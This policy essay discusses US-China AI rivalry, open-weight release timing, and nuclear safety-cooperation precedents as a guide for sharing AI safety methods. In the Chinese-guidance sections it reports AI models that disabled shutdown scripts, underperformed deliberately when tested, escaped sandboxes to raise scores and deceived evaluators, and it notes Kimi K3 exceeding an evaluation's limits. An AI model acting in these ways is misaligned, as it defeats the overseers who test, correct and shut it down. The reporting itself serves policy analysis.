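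A developer could delay releasing a model's weights until Chinese models have roughly caught up. If the model is 10 points ahead of the best Chinese one on a general index and Chinese developers advance at 14 points a year, its developer could release the weights after about nine months without giving them anything much better than their own. In the meantime, defenders could use the model to find and repair flaws. But the model might still be far ahead at hacking or biology when the general scores are close, so the developer would need to compare those abilities separately before choosing a date.

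Laboratories also cannot control how long a delay in releasing weights remains useful. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that continues, a long delay will mostly keep a model from people who could soon run a similar one at home.

Testing a model before its weights are released can show whether a longer delay is necessary. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers examined the model in the interval and published their first results on 23 July. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but they had no power to postpone the release. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

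The order of events was still useful because defenders learned what the model could do before anyone could download it. But the testers had only a week, so they ran just a few hacking tests and estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. With more time, they could have tested it on biology or tried further training, as Thinking Machines arranged for its Inkling models. The developer would also have to promise in advance what it would do if the results were bad.

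Once a model's weights are published, its licence does little to prevent misuse. Kimi K3's licence requires some large businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but a criminal can ignore the licence. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at certain points in the supply chain.

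Filtering the training data could make the weights safer to publish. If a developer removes papers on making viruses more infectious, for example, users who train away the model's refusals will get much less dangerous information from it.

Filtering has two weaknesses. A determined user can restore the missing knowledge by training the model on the removed papers or letting it search for them, though the user must first know what to look for. Some dangerous skills are also hard to separate from useful ones. A developer can remove a few thousand papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what it needs to attack software. Filtering is therefore more promising against biological weapons than against hacking, where the measured American lead matters most.

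### Would withholding drive users to Chinese models?

Critics have long argued that controls on American models would fail because users could turn to open ones. In 2024, when Washington was considering export curbs on closed models, the analyst Josep Bori doubted that they would be effective while the industry was shifting towards open models, according to Verdict's *Will US export curbs on proprietary AI models be effective?*

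Chinese models have since strengthened this objection. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that by July 2026 many companies preferred them to more powerful but more expensive American ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese models as the global default for developers who want weights they can download and alter. If Washington restricted American open models as well, those developers would have even less reason to choose an American one, and China would gain influence over the software that other countries build on.

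Supporters of withholding can reply that only the strongest models need protection. The companies that CNA describes knew that better American models existed and chose cheaper ones. They weren't waiting for the weights of Mythos, so the United States loses few of these users by withholding them. It would lose many more by restricting ordinary open models, and Chinese laboratories already have most of what that would protect.

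This reply works only if American companies publish good models below the frontier, which they have often been slow to do. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, below the 145.8 of Alibaba's slightly older Qwen3-235B. A stronger American release then could have competed with Qwen without teaching Alibaba much.

The Manhattan Institute proposes that American laboratories publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of each model's risks. In return, they would receive the protection from antitrust law that they have asked Congress for so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation.

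The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because each must be strong enough to beat its Chinese competitors and safe enough to publish. Chinese laboratories can also learn from a model that beats every Chinese open model, though they may not gain much. By the conversion above, an American model 2 points ahead of the best Chinese one would offer them less than two months of progress, and less still if they had stronger unreleased models. American companies could also win users on price and security without being ahead in ability.

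## Has sharing safety methods with a rival worked?

Supporters of the separation proposal hope that a rival will adopt the safety methods it receives, and that the exchange will last while the two countries compete. There is little evidence from AI on either point so far. The United States has a longer record of discussing nuclear weapons with rivals, first with the Soviet Union and later with China.

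### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code, so a thief or an officer acting without orders can't use it. American officials explained the idea to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans.

The first permissive action links (PALs) were little more than combination locks. A Soviet engineer could understand the principle and design a lock for Soviet weapons without learning how an American warhead worked. Later PALs were part of the warhead's electronics, so explaining one could reveal the warhead's design or a way around the lock.

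In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ding found that success depended on the technology's complexity and the trust between the two sides. Sharing complex technology requires engineers from both countries to work closely together, which risks exposing each side's secrets.

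The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its own weapons. Its leaders had good reasons to want firm control of them anyway, so it is hard to know how much the American explanation contributed.

In 1982, China asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, brought the request back to Washington after visiting China's nuclear test site that year, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. By 1994, Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues thought China might have got help from Russia instead.

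The treaty was a stronger objection to helping Pakistan than to helping China. It forbids nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons, and it recognises as nuclear powers only countries that tested a weapon before 1967, which includes China but not Pakistan. Washington also worried about readiness, a concern RAND cites. Pakistan had to consider whether a foreign lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable its weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar danger in AI, where a partner could hide a backdoor in shared software.

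Some AI safety methods are as easy to explain as the first PALs. An American laboratory can advise a Chinese one to run a second program that checks a model's answers, and Chinese engineers can write that program themselves. To stop skilled attackers, they might also need the private collection of attacks that the Americans used to train their own program, and sharing that would be more like explaining a later PAL.

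AI safeguards are a harder case than PALs in two other ways. Some safety methods make a model more capable, whereas a lock doesn't increase a warhead's explosive power. Governments also keep their warheads under guard, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

### The exchange between nuclear laboratories

American laboratories had more success teaching China to keep track of nuclear material. From 1984 the Department of Energy trained Chinese scientists in safeguards, the measurements and records that show whether material is missing. By July 1994 five of them had completed long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven National Laboratory. Hecker reports that these scientists laid the foundation of China's safeguards system and set up accounting programmes, starting with the country's two nuclear power plants. This is good evidence that China adopted the methods,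 because the scientists who learned them in America applied them at home.

Chinese weapons scientists wanted contact too. In February 1994 a delegation that included scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, visited Los Alamos and two other American weapons laboratories. Hecker took a team to the academy that October.

The United States learned a lot from such contacts. By May 1994, Los Alamos scientists had concluded that China kept its weapons safe mainly through careful handling. Its warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside accidentally goes off at one point.

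The contacts did not slow China's weapons programme. China tested a nuclear device during the week of Hecker's October visit, without his knowledge. The test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads, according to research by Hui Zhang of Harvard that Hecker cites.

The American government then adopted a policy very similar to the separation proposal. Hecker's hosts had suggested eight subjects for joint work, including safeguards, computational physics, lasers and the behaviour of materials under shock. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 American and Chinese scientists spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine several technologies to protect nuclear material.

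Hecker thinks the American laboratories lost their close ties with Chinese weapons scientists because of the limits. The permitted subjects were also marginal to the Chinese side. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on safeguards and related matters, and that the academy was much more interested in basic science. Chinese AI laboratories might also have little interest in an exchange that left out most of what their engineers do.

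Hecker's account also gives sceptics some support. He believes Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories did research than in particular secrets. The Chinese academy later rebuilt itself on the American model, using supercomputers and laboratory experiments to maintain its weapons without nuclear tests. It got much of what it needed from published work or from returning scientists who had trained in the West, but the visits may also have helped. If so, China gained some capability from meetings at which nobody revealed a classified fact. Hecker, who favours cooperation, stresses that China developed its weapons mainly through its own work.

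The nuclear exchange was easier to keep separate from capabilities than an AI exchange would be, because a better way to measure plutonium doesn't make a warhead more powerful. It was also more one-sided, because the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and China about 45. The gap in AI is a matter of months, so American laboratories could expect to learn more in return.

### The Cox Report

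The laboratory exchange ended in a spying scandal. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a warhead used on American submarine-launched missiles. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox began investigating transfers of missile and space technology in 1998 and later extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. Its report concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons.

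The *New York Times* reported the alleged theft in March 1999, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

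A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably sped up some of its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. It also urged a separate assessment of the laboratories' contacts with China, noting that these contacts could help with safety and nonproliferation.

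The joint projects began two years later, so they were not the source of the information the informant revealed. Earlier visits are harder to rule out as the source. But this distinction had little effect on the political response. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

An attempt to restart the exchange failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in China's weapons programme, wanted it to describe the earlier cooperation as "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial".

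Hu explained to Hecker why Qian would not give way. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report, and even friends and relatives of the scientists who had built the country's weapons thought the scientists had stolen the designs. American accusations about distillation could have a similar effect, because they insult the engineers who would have to use any safety method the United States shared.

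Civilian cooperation recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material. A nuclear security training centre they had planned together opened in Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes the methods also reached China's weapons sites through civilian institutes, but he admits Americans can't be sure how much the military adopted, because they lost direct contact.

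### A science agreement without critical technologies

More recently, the two governments have tried to separate the subjects they cooperate on from those they don't across all of science. They signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979 and usually renewed it every five years. As relations worsened, they extended it for only six months in August 2023 and again in February 2024, the South China Morning Post reports. They signed a revised version on 13 December 2024, several months after the second extension was due to expire.

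*US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the revised US-China science and technology agreement covers only basic research and excludes the development of critical and emerging technologies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that an American official gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what the two governments could still share. The agreement also strengthens rules on researcher safety and on each side's access to the other's data. Some Republicans still objected that Biden should have left the decision to Trump.

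The agreement shows that the two governments can accept a narrower exchange when a broad one becomes too controversial. It was also compatible with tighter controls, since the Biden administration signed it while expanding restrictions on semiconductors and other technology, as CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* points out. The text drew hardly any attention when it appeared in April 2025.

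The agreement is a poor model for AI because it separates basic research from the development of sensitive technology, while the separation proposal divides safety from capability. Earthquake readings are unlikely to help either country's armed forces much, but basic research in AI can lead to stronger models, as the work on induction heads did. A private test for deception might be safer to share, but AI is on the American government's list of critical and emerging technologies, so officials could easily decide that the agreement excludes the test.

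### What Chinese safety rules cover

China already has its own guidance on many of the dangers that American safety researchers study. On 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the Chinese cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a new list of AI risks and ways to reduce them, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that a model may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators or hide its real abilities. It also says that AI shows signs of accelerating self-improvement, and that people should watch whether this outpaces their ability to predict and control it. The committee criticises the safeguards of closed models because outsiders can't easily audit them, and those of open models because users can remove them and no developer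 can repair every copy.

The same list includes foreign export controls, because they can interrupt the supply of chips, software and services. A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews argues that the two countries therefore come to the talks with different ideas of what threatens them. China's safety guidance includes chip controls, even if American negotiators want to keep them out of the safety talks.

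ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes the framework's contents as recommendations, and a company breaks no law by ignoring them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers an earlier version, explains that the Cyberspace Administration was in no hurry to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, and instead kept its influence through yearly updates. OhmyNews describes how the guidance can still matter later, by shaping national standards that then shape each industry's rules and companies' practices.

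China has gone further on AI agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that three government bodies issued a policy in May 2026 directing developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users are supposed to keep the final say over decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world.

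### What Chinese institutions test

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tests models and publishes some of the results. Its safety benchmark used to focus on harmful content, attacks and application safety. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a new version, released in February 2026, adds deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT also invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

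A benchmark shows what testers consider important, but not how a company responds to a bad result. Foreign tests suggest that Chinese practice is weaker than Chinese guidance, since the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not stop either model from working on cyberattacks. Kimi K3 has also acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, though so have leading American models.

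### Where China's safety ideas came from

Some of the knowledge behind China's guidance clearly came from abroad. TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and broke out of an isolated environment into real systems to raise their scores. The last case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent in July. TC260 cites only unnamed industry reports, so Chinese officials may have needed only public accounts.

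In its May 2026 essay, the state think tank CICIR cites the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI has become a global issue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The safety report is public, so the citation is evidence for the value of publishing safety research more than of exchanging it privately.

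There is less evidence of direct contact. Stephen Casper commented on the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November, but this doesn't show that Z.AI changed how it builds models. The best-documented case of a Chinese developer using an American safety method is DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI, which Anthropic had already published.

The Carnegie Endowment describes the 2025 version of the TC260 framework as the joint work of China's leading experts on AI policy and testing, with contributions from companies including Alibaba and Huawei. These contributors could have reached many of the same conclusions without foreign help. Chinese officials also have their own reasons to worry about AI. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure.

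The nuclear record includes a clearer example of talks that changed minds. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they replied that it was not a problem in China. Several visits and workshops, with evidence from the September 11 attacks and from abandoned Soviet nuclear material, persuaded them to take it more seriously. Chinese agencies then worked with American ones to secure sites before the Olympics. Hecker could see the change because he knew what his colleagues had believed beforehand. A similar record for AI would have to show what a Chinese laboratory tested before and after an exchange.

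### Whether exchange survives controls

The AI talks began 12 days after the American accusations of September 2026. They continued after the November rule on rented chips, which came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Counting the science agreement of 2024, the two governments have kept talking or cooperating despite new controls or accusations three times in two years.

Political crises have done more damage. Besides the dialogues that China suspended over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Kimmel recalls major cutbacks in contact after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and after a collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter. Unlike those crises, the Cox Report involved accusations against the laboratories in the exchange. It accused the American laboratories of losing secrets and the Chinese laboratories of using stolen ones. An AI exchange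 would be hardest to sustain if someone accused its own participants of passing on capabilities.

The 2026 talks have not yet faced that test. They have lasted less than three months and mainly involve officials. The engineers at Moonshot or DeepSeek whose work the American agencies attacked are not known to have exchanged any safety methods through the talks. Meanwhile, research restrictions have ended other contacts, including the university partnerships cut after the Pentagon's audits.

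Unofficial contact has often lasted longer. Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, has helped run a dialogue on nuclear security with Chinese experts since 2018. Thorpe, writing for the organisation, says it continued when official channels were down. Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005 and kept meeting scientists from the Chinese weapons programme, although travel restrictions after 2013 meant most of the meetings had to take place in China.

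Hecker cites a review in which Brad Roberts of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that semi-official nuclear dialogues with China helped each side understand the other's terms, doctrines and fears, but did not lead to lasting changes in policy or do much to reduce mistrust.
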